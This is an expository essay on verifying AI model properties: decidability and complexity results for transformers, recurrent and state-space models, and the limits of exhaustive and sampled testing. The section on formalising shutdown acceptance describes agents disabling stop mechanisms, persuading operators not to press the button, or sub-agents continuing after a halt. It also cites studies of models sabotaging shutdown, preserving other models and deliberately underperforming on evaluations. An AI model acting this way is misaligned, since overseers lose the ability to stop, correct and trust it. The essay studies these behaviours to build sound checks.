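Suppose a model would give harmful replies to 20,000 of a million prompts, and a classifier recognises 99% of them. The developer then trains the model until the classifier flags nothing. If the training fixes exactly the replies that the classifier flagged, 200 harmful ones remain, but an exhaustive check of all million prompts with the classifier finds no violations. The number could be higher, because training may also produce kinds of harm that the classifier misses. The 99% figure would then no longer apply, because it was measured on the original replies.

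Some imperfect oracles avoid this problem because they reject every bad output, along with some good ones. A model that always passes such an oracle never produces a bad output. Some static analysers work this way, rejecting any program that they cannot prove free of a certain fault, such as reading memory outside a list's limits. This fault has an exact definition, so someone can prove that the analyser never misses it. Nobody can give such a proof for harmfulness unless the oracle is very strict, such as one that approves only replies from a list that people have read and accepted.

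When a language model serves as the oracle, the result depends partly on which model is the judge. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of how well models follow their developers' published rules, therefore records each result for a combination of rules, tested model and judge model. In its main analysis, each model judges its own answers against its own developer's rules. This tests whether a model's answers fit its own reading of the rules. If the model misunderstands a rule, it may break the rule in an answer and then approve that answer as judge.

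### Two formal versions of "the model must accept shutdown"

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models and plans to use it in training. The rules listed in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) differ widely in how easy they are to check. One requires a model's sub-agents to operate under limits at least as strict as the model's own. If the limits are lists of permitted actions, a program can check this exactly by testing whether the sub-agent's list is a subset of the model's. Another rule forbids models to conceal their actions, which a program could not check without a definition of concealment.

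According to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), the code would also require that Microsoft's AI never resist correction or shutdown. To check the shutdown part, someone has to decide what counts as resisting. For example, an agent might run for N steps, taking the one action it scores highest at each step. An authorised person may send it a stop signal at most once per run.

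**Version 1.** In every run, if the stop signal comes at step t, where t ≤ N − 2, the agent either halts at step t + 1, or saves its work at step t + 1 and halts at step t + 2.

This is a safety property with a deadline, and a small automaton can check it. The property covers only what happens after the signal, so if the agent disables the stop mechanism at step 3 and no signal ever reaches it, the run passes. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) found that several models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even when explicitly instructed not to interfere.

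We can close this gap by logging the signal when the person presses the button instead of when the agent receives it. The agent that disabled the mechanism then fails the check, because it keeps working after the press. But an agent still passes if it talks the person out of pressing the button, or if its sub-agents carry on after it halts and the log doesn't include their actions. Gibson reports that the draft requires sub-agents to honour shutdown instructions too.

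**Version 2.** Each task x in D has two prompts. The prompt x⁺ adds that the operator will shut the agent down at step 10, and x⁻ adds that the agent may run until it finishes. For every x in D, the agent's first nine actions are the same on x⁺ as on x⁻.

Version 2 is a hyperproperty, and it covers forms of resistance that nobody thought to list. If messages count as actions, an agent fails if it pleads with the operator only when it expects a shutdown. But version 2 doesn't cover what the agent does at step 10 or later. It also forbids some good behaviour, such as saving work early when the agent has nine steps left. And an agent that routinely terminates all background processes, including the stop mechanism, passes because it does so on both prompts.

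Requiring both versions catches that last agent if the log records button presses and someone presses the button in at least one run. It doesn't catch an agent that, whatever the prompt says about shutdown, persuades every operator never to press the button. Both versions also cover only the agent's own shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported on a working paper in which seven models, given a task that would lead to another model's shutdown, acted to preserve that model.

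### The kinds of property compared

The bounds in this table are those that make it possible, at least in principle, to check every case.

| Kind of property | Example | Domain | Bound it needs | Exact oracle or proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single output | Never contains a listed string | All outputs the model can give to inputs in D | Maximum input and output length | Exact for the literal string; a proxy for "never reveals the password" |
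| Input and output | Rejects every message that contains all the listed words | Inputs in D, each with its output | Maximum input length | Exact if a program can compute the condition |
| Comparison of runs | Same loan decision when only gender changes | Pairs of related inputs in D, with their outputs | Maximum input length | Exact once someone has fixed R; a proxy for fairness in a broader sense |
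| Action sequence, safety | No payment before approval | Finite sequences of actions | Finite set of actions and maximum number of steps | Exact for the labels; a proxy if the labelling can be wrong |
| Action sequence, liveness | Eventually answers every request | Infinite sequences of actions | Finite number of system states, or a deadline that turns it into a safety property | Exact for the labels; a proxy if the labelling can be wrong |
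| Honesty, intent or harmfulness | Never gives a harmful answer | Outputs, together with the context or internal states on which the property depends | Maximum input and output length, and an oracle that always halts | Proxy |

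## Which bounds make the question decidable for language models?

Satisfiability is the question of whether a model accepts at least one string. Limiting input length makes it decidable for every transformer whose output a program can compute. Fixed precision makes it decidable for the main architectures, even if inputs can have any length. Precision that grows with the logarithm of the input's length is not enough to make it decidable.

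These results depend on what a paper means by "transformer". In every version, an attention head gives each position in the text a score, turns the scores into weights and returns the weighted average of the vectors stored at those positions. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, describe three ways to compute the weights:

| Kind of attention | How it computes the weights | Weights for the scores 2, 5 and 5 |
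|---|---|---|
| Softmax | In proportion to e raised to the score | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 |
| Average-hard, or hardmax | Equally among the positions with the highest score | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Unique-hard | All on one position with the highest score, here the leftmost | 0, 1, 0 |

Deployed language models use softmax, but theorists often study the two hard versions because the exponential function makes softmax difficult to analyse. Definitions also differ in how the model gets information about word order. A position embedding supplies numbers that depend on a token's position, while a mask hides some positions from an attention head, usually all the later ones.

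### Undecidable cases

Sälzer and colleagues study encoders, which read a whole string and then accept or reject it. Their encoders use hardmax and no mask, and the position embedding encodes each position i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i. No algorithm can decide, for every encoder of this kind, whether it accepts at least one string.

The proof uses a puzzle with tiles. The puzzle specifies a finite set of tile types, a first tile, a last tile, and rules about which types can be neighbours within a row or within a column. Row 1 has one tile, row 2 has two, and so on:

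x₁  
x₂ x₃  
x₄ x₅ x₆

We have to decide whether we can fill some number of complete rows without breaking a rule. Such puzzles can describe computations. Each row represents a Turing machine's memory at one step, the rules make each row follow from the one above, and the last tile means the machine has stopped. An algorithm that settled every such puzzle would therefore solve the halting problem.

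If we write the tiles in a line, row by row, we get a string. For any given puzzle, Sälzer and colleagues construct an encoder with four layers that accepts exactly the strings that solve it:

1. Row r ends at position 1 + 2 + … + r, so the sums in the position embedding allow two layers to compute each tile's row and column.
2. The third layer has three attention heads. From position k in row r, they select positions k − 1, k + 1 and k + r. Position k + r holds the tile directly below. For example, x₂ is in row 2, and x₄ is below it. The layer then checks the rules for these neighbours.
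3. The fourth layer gathers the results at the last position, and the encoder accepts if it has found no violation.

This encoder accepts some string if and only if the puzzle has a solution, so satisfiability is undecidable too.

It was unclear at first whether the result depended on hardmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) then proved undecidability for softmax transformers with only two attention layers, no position embedding and no mask. These models can count tokens but cannot detect their order. The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in whole numbers, because no algorithm can decide this for every equation.

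Take the equation x² − 2y² = 1, and let a string with x a's and y b's stand for the pair (x, y). The string aaabb stands for (3, 2), which is a solution because 9 − 8 = 1. With an end marker, the string has six positions, and the transformer can check the equation as follows:

1. An attention head with equal weights computes the share of a's, which is 3/6.
2. Each position with an a keeps the value 3/6, and every other position sets it to 0. Averaging again gives (3 × 3/6)/6 = 9/36, which is x² divided by the square of the length.
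3. The same steps give 4/36 for the b's and 1/36 for the end marker.
4. The transformer computes 9/36 − 2 × 4/36 − 1/36 = 0 and accepts.

Softmax can do this because it gives equal weights when all scores are equal. The construction extends to systems of quadratic equations, which can express every polynomial equation. The undecidability result no longer holds with only one attention layer.

Neither proof needs much precision. On a string of 1,000 tiles, the tiling encoder can store a position in 10 bits and the largest sum, 500,500, in 19. Doubling the length adds one bit to the position and two to the sum. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange therefore find that satisfiability remains undecidable when the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and *The Counting Power of Transformers* notes that its constructions also work at this precision. However, no fixed number of bits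 is enough for all inputs.

### Limiting the length

If inputs have at most n symbols, checking every input answers the question for any encoder that a computer can run, whatever kind of attention or position embedding it uses.

For every class of encoders that run in polynomial time, the bounded question is in NP when n is written in unary and in NEXPTIME when n is written in binary. The matching hardness results apply to classes that include the expressive encoders from the tiling proof. They follow from the same proof with a limit on the number of rows, which makes the tiling puzzle decidable but still hard.

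The notation affects only the length of the question, not the work needed for a particular check. Complexity classes measure running time relative to that length.

For a large language model, the unary result is usually more informative because the question includes the model, and a file with billions of weights is much longer than a limit of one million written in unary. A bad prompt that fits in the context window is therefore short compared with the question, and one run can confirm it. The binary result matters more for a small model with a huge length limit, where even writing down a bad input could take time exponential in the size of the question.

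### Limiting the precision

Fixed precision can make a model give long strings the same scores as short ones. In the toy model whose count of b's stops at 3, for example, every string longer than three symbols has the same scores as one of the 14 non-empty strings of at most three symbols, so checking those 14 shows whether the property holds for inputs of every length.

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove a general version for encoders with softmax or hardmax, b-bit arithmetic and no mask. The position embedding must be periodic, repeating every p positions. If such an encoder accepts any string, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size, which counts the vocabulary, layers, attention heads, dimensions, p and b.

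The period p and the limited precision both matter. If two positions hold the same token and are a multiple of p apart, they start with the same vector. Each attention head attends to the whole string, so these positions also have the same vector in every later layer. With a vocabulary of V tokens, each layer therefore has at most V × p different vectors, however long the string is.

Suppose we know these vectors and read the string from left to right, adding up the sums that the attention heads need. Each running total has b bits, so the number of possible combinations of totals is at most exponential in the encoder's size. In a long enough string, the same combination must occur at two points a multiple of p apart. We can delete the text between them without changing the final totals or the position embeddings of the remaining tokens, so the encoder still accepts. Repeating this gives an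 accepted string below the length bound.

Satisfiability for these encoders is therefore in NEXPTIME. The certificate is an accepted string of at most exponential length, and running the encoder on it takes at most exponential time.

The problem remains decidable with an arbitrary position embedding, because b bits can represent only 2ᵇ values. If position numbers wrap around on overflow, they repeat after at most 2ᵇ positions. If they stay at the largest value, all later positions get the same embedding. For encoders of this second kind, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that satisfiability is NEXPTIME-hard.

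The hardness proof doesn't cover periodic embeddings. It uses tiling puzzles with exponentially many rows, and the encoder has to reject strings that are too long. With a periodic embedding, rejecting them seems to require an exponentially large period p. Since p counts towards the encoder's size, the encoder would be too large for a polynomial-time reduction. The exact complexity for periodic embeddings is still unknown.

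Any check at fixed precision also has to specify the order of additions. With two significant decimal digits, (10 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 10, because each addition rounds down, but 10 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 11. Li and Cotterell point out in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) that the result of softmax can depend on this order. A proof for one order may therefore not hold on hardware that adds the same numbers in a different order.

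### Masks and doubly exponential strings

The argument for cutting strings down to exponential length relies on every attention head attending to the whole string. Language models that generate text normally use a mask to hide later positions. With this mask, the thousandth "a" can attend to more text than the tenth, so their vectors can differ even with a periodic position embedding. Tracking V × p vectors per layer is then no longer enough.

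Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, study transformers with unique-hard attention that get information about order only from masks. They prove that satisfiability is EXPSPACE-complete for these models, so it is decidable but needs exponential memory in the worst case. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same strings is also EXPSPACE-complete. A developer would face this problem when trying to prove that a compressed model behaves exactly like the original on inputs of every length.

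Satisfiability is this hard because small transformers can enforce very long counts. One of the paper's examples has strings of this form:

0000a#0001b#0010c# … 1111b#

Each block contains a four-bit number, a letter and a # sign. At each #, an attention head finds the most recent earlier # and checks that the number has increased by one. Another head checks that each letter can be next to the previous letter. If the transformer also checks that the count starts at 0000 and ends at 1111, every string it accepts has exactly 16 blocks, or 96 symbols. With 20-bit numbers, an accepted string has about 23 million symbols, but the transformer's size grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

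Much longer strings become necessary if the count restarts at 0000 each time it reaches 1111. Each full count then forms a row, and the numbers label its columns. An attention head can find the previous block with the same number, which is in the same column one row earlier. Each column therefore works like a memory cell whose content can change from row to row.

With N-bit numbers there are 2ᴺ such cells, which together can hold a binary number with 2ᴺ digits. The transformer can accept only strings that list all of that number's values in order, which takes at least 2^(2ᴺ) rows. For N = 3, the eight cells require at least 256 rows, and for N = 8, the 256 cells require more than 10⁷⁷. A small transformer can therefore reject every string shorter than this and still accept a longer one.

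No context window can hold 10⁷⁷ tokens, so any realistic length limit excludes these strings. If the length limit is written in unary, satisfiability is in NP for these transformers too, because running the transformer once on a string is enough to confirm that it accepts the string. EXPSPACE-completeness is therefore a serious obstacle to guaranteeing a property for inputs of every length, but it is a poor measure of how hard it is to check a model within its context window.

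Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that exponential memory is always enough by translating the transformer into linear temporal logic, a language for statements about order such as "an a comes directly before every b". Each attention head copies one vector instead of averaging several, so only finitely many numbers can arise even if the weights are arbitrary fractions. The formula is therefore at most exponentially larger than the transformer, and a known algorithm decides whether some string satisfies it, using memory polynomial in the formula's length.

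The difficulty of deciding satisfiability depends heavily on how attention heads break ties. Suppose every head sees only earlier positions and chooses the leftmost one with the highest score. Searching for a column number then finds the oldest matching block instead of the most recent, so the columns no longer work as memory cells that each row can overwrite. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that satisfiability is in NEXPTIME for these transformers. They suggest looking for other kinds of transformer that cannot encode large counters, which may make them easier to verify.

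The difficulty of the problem is less clear for softmax attention with a mask. At fixed precision, the problem is decidable if the model has no position embedding. A checker can read the string once and keep, for each layer and each possible vector at the current position, the running totals an attention head would need. There are exponentially many possible vectors, so this takes at most exponential memory.

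The hardness proof doesn't transfer directly to softmax transformers, which may not be able to encode equally large counters. Li and Cotterell show that fixed-precision softmax transformers whose attention heads see all earlier positions recognise exactly the sets of strings definable in a fragment of temporal logic. The fragment's only operator for order is "at some earlier position", but the memory cells in the proof depend on an operator for "the most recent position where". Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how compactly fixed-precision softmax transformers can describe sets of strings.

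### Recurrent networks

A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and stores what it keeps from earlier tokens in a fixed-length list of numbers, called its hidden state. If these numbers are exact fractions, the network can store a string of any length in one of them. For example, it could replace the stored number p with (u + p)/2 each time it reads a bit u. Starting from 0, the bits 1, 0 and 1 give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.625. In binary, 0.625 is 0.101, whose digits after the point are the bits in reverse order.

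Bollig uses this encoding to prove that satisfiability is undecidable for recurrent networks with rational weights. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem. Given a list of pairs of strings, such as (1, 10) and (01, 1), the problem is to decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repetition allowed, produces the same string when we join the left-hand parts as when we join the right-hand parts. These two pairs in order give 101 on both sides, but no algorithm can solve the problem for every list. Bollig constructs a network that reads a sequence of pairs and outputs exactly ½ if the two joined strings are equal. The network therefore accepts some input if and only if the problem has a solution.

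Storing a string this way takes one bit for each bit of the string, which is impossible at fixed precision. If the hidden state has D numbers of k bits each, it has at most 2^(kD) possible values. As Bergsträßer and colleagues note, the network is then equivalent to a finite automaton with that many states. An algorithm can then decide satisfiability by checking whether the automaton can reach an accepting state.

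Suppose a network's state consists of D = 2 numbers with k = 2 bits each, which gives 16 possible states. Both numbers start at 0. Reading b adds one to the first number, wrapping from 3 back to 0, and switches the second between 0 and 1. Reading a changes nothing. The network accepts if the state is (2, 1) at the end of the string.

Reading b's takes the network from (0, 0) to (1, 1), (2, 0), (3, 1) and back to (0, 0). No other state is reachable, so the network never accepts. Following eight transitions, two from each reachable state, proves this for strings of every length. Testing only the strings of at most 15 symbols would take 65,534 runs.

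This search becomes impractical as the hidden state grows. A hidden state of 1,000 16-bit numbers has 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible values, although the network may be able to reach only some of them.

### State-space models

A state-space model also reads its input one token at a time, but each layer updates its state by a linear rule:

h(t) = G · h(t − 1) + u(t)

Here h(t) is the state after t tokens and u(t) depends on the layer's current input. In a time-invariant model, the matrix G is always the same. In a diagonal model, G multiplies each number in the state by its own factor, which can depend on the current input.

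Alsmann and Lange (2025) find in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* that satisfiability is undecidable for both types of state space model with exact arithmetic. They construct a model that reads a list of supposed steps of a two-counter machine, a kind of machine that can carry out any computation. The model adds up the changes to the counters, checks that every step is legal and accepts only if the machine ends in its final state. The counters never exceed the length of the list, so they can be stored in a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the input's length, and the problem remains undecidable at that precision.

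When the length limit is written in unary, satisfiability is NP-complete for both diagonal and time-invariant models, as it is for expressive transformers. When the limit is written in binary, satisfiability is in NEXPTIME. It is also PSPACE-hard for diagonal models, but Alsmann and Lange prove only NP-hardness for time-invariant models.

If a fixed-precision state-space model with L layers, d dimensions and b bits per number accepts at least one string, it accepts one of length at most 2^(2Ldb). If every layer has the same state at two points in a longer string, we can delete the text between them without affecting anything that follows. The argument is simpler than the one for encoders because a state-space model's layers cannot go back to earlier tokens.

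A checker doesn't have to store the string either. It can guess one symbol at a time, update the states, count the symbols and discard the earlier text. For a model with 48 layers, 5,000 dimensions and 16-bit numbers, the states take less than half a megabyte and the counter takes less than one megabyte. A deterministic algorithm needs roughly the square of this memory, which is still polynomial, so the problem is in PSPACE. But the running time can be exponential, and 2Ldb is over seven million in this example.

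For diagonal models, Alsmann and Lange prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, and six bits per number are enough for hardness. Reducing a model from 16 bits to eight therefore doesn't put it in an easier class. These results assume that the bit width b is constant or written in unary. If b is written in binary, the upper bound rises to EXPSPACE, because a short description can then specify exponentially wide numbers.

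Verification has a lower complexity class for recurrent architectures (PSPACE) than for transformers with unique-hard attention (EXPSPACE), but both classes measure memory relative to the size of the model. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that, for some small transformers of this kind, any equivalent fixed-precision recurrent network is exponentially larger. Converting one of these transformers to a recurrent network before checking it would therefore remove much or all of the advantage.

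### The results compared

The complexities below are for the worst case over each class of models.

| Architecture and definition | Bound | Decidable? | Complexity of satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder with hardmax, no mask, and a position embedding that includes running sums | None, or precision logarithmic in the input's length | No | – |
| Softmax transformer with two attention layers, no mask and no position embedding | None, or precision logarithmic in the input's length | No | – |
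| Any class of encoders that run in polynomial time | Input length at most n | Yes | In NP for n in unary and in NEXPTIME for n in binary; complete for these classes if the expressive hardmax encoders are included |
| Encoder with softmax or hardmax, no mask and a periodic position embedding | Fixed precision | Yes | In NEXPTIME |
| Encoder with hardmax, no mask and an arbitrary position embedding | Fixed precision | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard |
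| Unique-hard attention with masks and no position embedding | None needed, because only finitely many values can arise | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Unique-hard attention that sees only earlier positions and picks the leftmost best match, with no position embedding | None needed, because only finitely many values can arise | Yes | In NEXPTIME |
| Recurrent network with rational weights | None | No | – |
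| Recurrent network with D numbers in its hidden state | k bits per number | Yes | Search through at most 2^(kD) states |
| State-space model, time-invariant or diagonal | None, or precision logarithmic in the input's length | No | – |
| State-space model, time-invariant or diagonal | Input length at most n | Yes | NP-complete for n in unary; in NEXPTIME for n in binary |
| Diagonal state-space model | Fixed precision of at least six bits, constant or in unary | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
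| Time-invariant state-space model | Fixed precision, in unary | Yes | NP-hard and in PSPACE |

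## How far does trying every input reach?

Trying every input is practical on ordinary hardware for up to a few billion inputs. That covers short strings over a small alphabet, the tokens in a large model's vocabulary taken one at a time, and networks that read a few rounded numbers, but not all three-token prompts.

### How fast the number of inputs grows

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a computer that runs the model a million times a second.

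| Input length | Number of inputs | Time to run them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 tokens | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | About four years |
| 4 tokens | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | About 200,000 years |

Each extra token multiplies the time by 50,000, so faster hardware helps little. A computer a million times faster would finish the four-token inputs in 72 days but would need about 10,000 years for five tokens. Even the original rate of a million runs a second is far too optimistic for a large language model.

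A smaller vocabulary helps more. In one day at the original speed, the computer could try every string of up to 35 symbols over a two-letter alphabet, or up to 13 symbols over a six-letter one. The number of possible replies to a single prompt grows in the same way.

### Why a black-box checker cannot skip an input

A black-box checker can run the model but can't read its weights. Suppose it approves a model after running every input in the domain except one, x. A second model could give the same outputs everywhere else and a forbidden output on x. The checker would get the same results and wrongly approve the second model too. A sound black-box checker must therefore run every input before it approves any model. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, likewise state that the worst-case number of runs is proportional to the size of the domain, which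 grows as Vⁿ under a length limit of n.

Picking inputs at random doesn't solve this problem. If only one input in the domain fails, and it is equally likely to be any of them, a checker that tries 10% of the inputs finds it 10% of the time. To find it 95% of the time, the checker has to try 95% of the domain.

The argument applies only to approval, since one counterexample is enough to reject a model. It also requires the second model to be possible. Suppose someone has proved that reordering a model's input only reorders its answers. The checker then needs to test only one order of each collection of symbols. For strings of up to seven symbols over an alphabet of six, this cuts the number of runs from 335,922 to 1,715. But the proof has to come from the weights or the architecture, because runs can't establish it unless they cover the full domain.

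### A perfect test score and 42 wrong answers

A domain of exactly that size appears in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), a study of small trained models. Transformer Programs, which Friedman and colleagues introduced in 2023, are restricted transformers whose trained weights can be converted into readable Python code. Lee and colleagues trained 2,160 of them, covering nine tasks, 48 model sizes and five random seeds.

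In the histogram task, the model receives a list and outputs how often each entry's value occurs in it. For the list 1, 5, 1, 2, the correct output is 2, 1, 2, 1. Each list has one to seven entries, and each entry is one of six possible values.

One histogram program answered every sampled test correctly. Lee and colleagues then used a solver, a tool that searches for values satisfying logical constraints, to look for an input that the program would get wrong. The solver found an input made up of seven 4s. The answer should be seven at every position, but the program returned six.

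The Python code showed that the program counts the seven 4s correctly, then picks its answer from a list of labels taken from the training data. No training example had the answer "seven", so the list stops at six and the program cannot give the correct answer. Only six of the 335,922 possible inputs have "seven" as a correct answer, one for each value.

Lee and colleagues ran a second model, of the same size but with a different seed, on all 335,922 inputs. It got 42 wrong. The errors were all six lists of seven identical values and 36 of the 216 lists in which the most common value occurs six times. The missing label can't explain those 36, because "six" was available as an answer.

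To repair the fault, they built about 45% of the training examples to contain high counts and retrained the model with five seeds. All five new models answered all 335,922 inputs correctly.

Sorting was harder to repair. Its domain has 19,530 lists of one to six items, each with five possible values. Five models trained on ordinary data each failed on 4 to 20 lists. After lists with many repeated values were added to the training data, the models correctly sorted every list of six identical values, but the average number of failures rose from 11 to about 48. After roughly 30 retraining runs with various data mixtures, one model sorted every list correctly, but another trained on the same mixture failed on 68.

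So the clean result applies to that one model and is little evidence about the training method. It is still valid even though it took 30 attempts, because an exhaustive check leaves no untested inputs on which the model could fail. If someone instead tested 30 faulty models on samples and kept the one with a perfect score, that model might have passed only because the samples missed its faults.

The table shows the result for the model selected in each of the nine tasks, after changes to training where these helped. A sampled answer counts as correct only if every part of it is right.

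| Task | Correct answers on sampled tests | Did the checks find a wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | No, on all 335,922 inputs |
| Sorting | 100% | No, on all 19,530 inputs |
| Double histogram: how many distinct values occur as often as this one | 100% | No, on lists of up to seven values |
| Reversing a list | 99.79% | Yes: 3, 1, 3 becomes 3, 3, 3 |
| Matching one kind of bracket | 98.60% | Yes |
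| Matching two kinds of bracket | 96.50% | Yes |
| Addition with position hints | 84.22% | Yes: 9 + 99 gives 107 |
| Addition | 76.30% | Yes: 19 + 22 gives 31 |
| Ranking values by frequency | 57.60% | Yes |

For the double histogram, running every input was also more practical than using the solver. The solver took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to rule out errors at length seven. That length includes a start marker, so each list has six values and there are only 46,656 lists, which means the solver covered fewer than eight per second. At length eight it did not finish within eight hours, so Lee and colleagues ran the program directly on all 279,936 lists and found no errors. In principle, though, solvers can rule out many inputs at once, and the verifier that Jiang and colleagues built for C-RASP covers inputs of every length.

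The double histogram model was also trained on lists of eight values, which neither method covered. There are 1,679,616 such lists, six times the number of seven-value lists.

Another limit is that the results apply only to the version of the model that the researchers ran. A Transformer Program blends several options at each choice during training, then is converted to a network with fixed choices, and then to Python code. These versions can give different results. One addition model got 90.5% of its sampled answers right while still blending options, but the code extracted from the same saved weights got 14.16%. The clean histogram and sorting results are for the networks with fixed choices, and they carry over to the Python code only if the conversion is exact.

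### What random tests would have shown

Suppose a tester had drawn 2,000 of the 335,922 histogram inputs uniformly at random for the model with 42 failures. The chance of missing all 42 is

(1 − 42/335,922)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

The tester would need about 24,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding at least one failing input. If the model failed on only one input, the same chance would take about a million draws, three times the number of inputs in the domain, because random draws repeat. In a domain this small, trying every input takes fewer runs than sampling for that one failure.

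If a fraction p of inputs fail, the chance that N tests all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, so after N clean tests we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. *R-BED* (2026) lists the exact number of clean tests needed: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 discussion by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. For the histogram model, 2,000 clean draws would put the failure rate below 0.15%, which still allows up to about 500 wrong answers.

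The bound holds only if the tests are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use. A thousand rewordings of ten prompts are not a thousand independent tests, and an attacker's prompts don't come from the tester's distribution. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also requires that the model pass because of a lasting property, not because it has learned to pass the tests. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect.

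How strongly a clean result, meaning no misbehavior on any tested prompt, supports a lower rate of harm depends heavily on how rare the harm is. Kaur calculates this for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. A clean result is about 14 times more likely if a model misbehaves on 1 in 200 prompts than if it misbehaves on 1 in 100, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times more likely at a rate of 1 in 2,000 than at 1 in 1,000.

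Certifying a very low failure rate takes an enormous number of tests. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) estimates that a rate below one in a billion requires about three billion clean runs. The paper proposes proving as much as possible and sampling the rest. For example, suppose a proof covers all but a millionth of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur. The failure rate among the remaining inputs then only has to be below one in a thousand, which takes about 3,000 clean runs on inputs sampled from that remainder to certify. Exhaustively testing the most common inputs could replace the proof.

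### Single tokens in large models

Researchers can test every input to a large language model if they vary only one token of the prompt. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten models with up to 70 billion parameters and vocabularies of 32,000 to 262,144 tokens. The search was for glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that make a model's output inconsistent with its input. In one example, a model correctly describes "fort awesome" as an icon library, but describes a game about building forts when the same letters arrive as the single token "fortawesome".

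Tang and colleagues asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, which comes to about 5.5 million prompts. They took the most probable next token each time to make the results repeatable. The models failed at least one of the three tasks on between 11.86% and 19.50% of tokens, depending on the model. Counting characters may be an unfairly hard test, but the models failed even to repeat about 8% of tokens.

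Testing a few dozen random tokens would have revealed failure rates this high, but enumeration also gives the complete list of failing tokens, which the repair depends on. Tang and colleagues replace a listed token with other tokens that spell the same text, if they find a replacement that works. This fixed 85% of glitch tokens on average and, by design, does not change prompts that contain no listed token. The repair also reduced unsafe replies. When Tang and colleagues inserted glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests, the models gave unsafe replies to 23.4% of them before the repair and 6.1% after it.

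These tests try every token, but only in three fixed prompts, so a token that passes may still cause trouble in a different sentence or next to a different token. Running three tests on every pair of tokens from the largest of these vocabularies would take about six and a half years at 1,000 prompts a second.

### Networks with a few rounded inputs

A network that reads real numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, but rounding can make the number finite. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) applies this to ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system's designers had computed the advice in advance and stored it in a huge table, then trained networks to approximate the table in a form small enough to fit on board.

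Jia and Rinard's networks read five measurements: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. They put a rounding step in front of the network that moves each measurement to the nearest value in the original table. With 32 distances, 41 values for each angle and four for each speed, there are

32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672

combinations. Whatever the sensors measure, the network only ever receives one of these.

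Running all 860,672 combinations on one processor core took 0.384 seconds for a small network and 0.866 seconds for a larger one, so the larger network ran about a million times a second. ReluVal, a verifier that analyses the network's internal calculations, needed 171 seconds to check a single property of the larger network without rounding. A single pass over the combinations is enough to check any number of properties of individual advisories.

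The comparison makes enumeration look slightly better than it is, because the rounded network is a different function from the original. Two nearly identical situations can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and get different advice. Jia and Rinard argue that this is acceptable for ACAS Xu, since simulations had already shown that looking up the nearest table entry works well. They recommend the method only where the application tolerates rounding and the grid is small. With ten inputs of 30 values each, the same check would take about 19 years.

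Correct advice at every grid point also doesn't guarantee that two aircraft stay apart throughout an encounter. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) extends the rounding idea from single advisories to sequences of them.

### Functions of one 32-bit number

A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a million runs a second would cover them all in 72 minutes. People who write mathematical software therefore check functions such as logarithms and exponentials on every 32-bit input. *RLIBM-32* (2021) found that several functions in glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, return an incorrectly rounded result for several million inputs, or around one in a thousand. Programmers have relied on this code for decades. *RLibm-MultiRound* (Park, Kim and Nagarakatte, 2025) presents a library that gives the correctly rounded result for every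 input under all four standard ways of rounding.

Trying every input becomes impractical when the input grows from 32 bits to 64. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia* (2025) reports exhaustive tests only for functions of one 32-bit number. A 64-bit number or a pair of 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and trying them all at a million a second would take about 585,000 years.

### When one run of each input is a proof

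Running the model on an input once shows what it does on that machine, but another machine may add the numbers in a different order and round differently. Jia and Rinard solve this by running the check on the software that will be deployed, or on an exact simulation of it.

*Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which the order of addition doesn't matter. The standard 32-bit format can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, exactly. Suppose that in each layer all the terms are whole multiples of the same unit, and that their absolute values add up to at most 2²⁴ units for every input. Then, barring extremely small or large units, no addition needs rounding, so running each input once is a proof for every order. The proof no longer holds if the hardware switches to a less precise format to save time, as many AI chips can.

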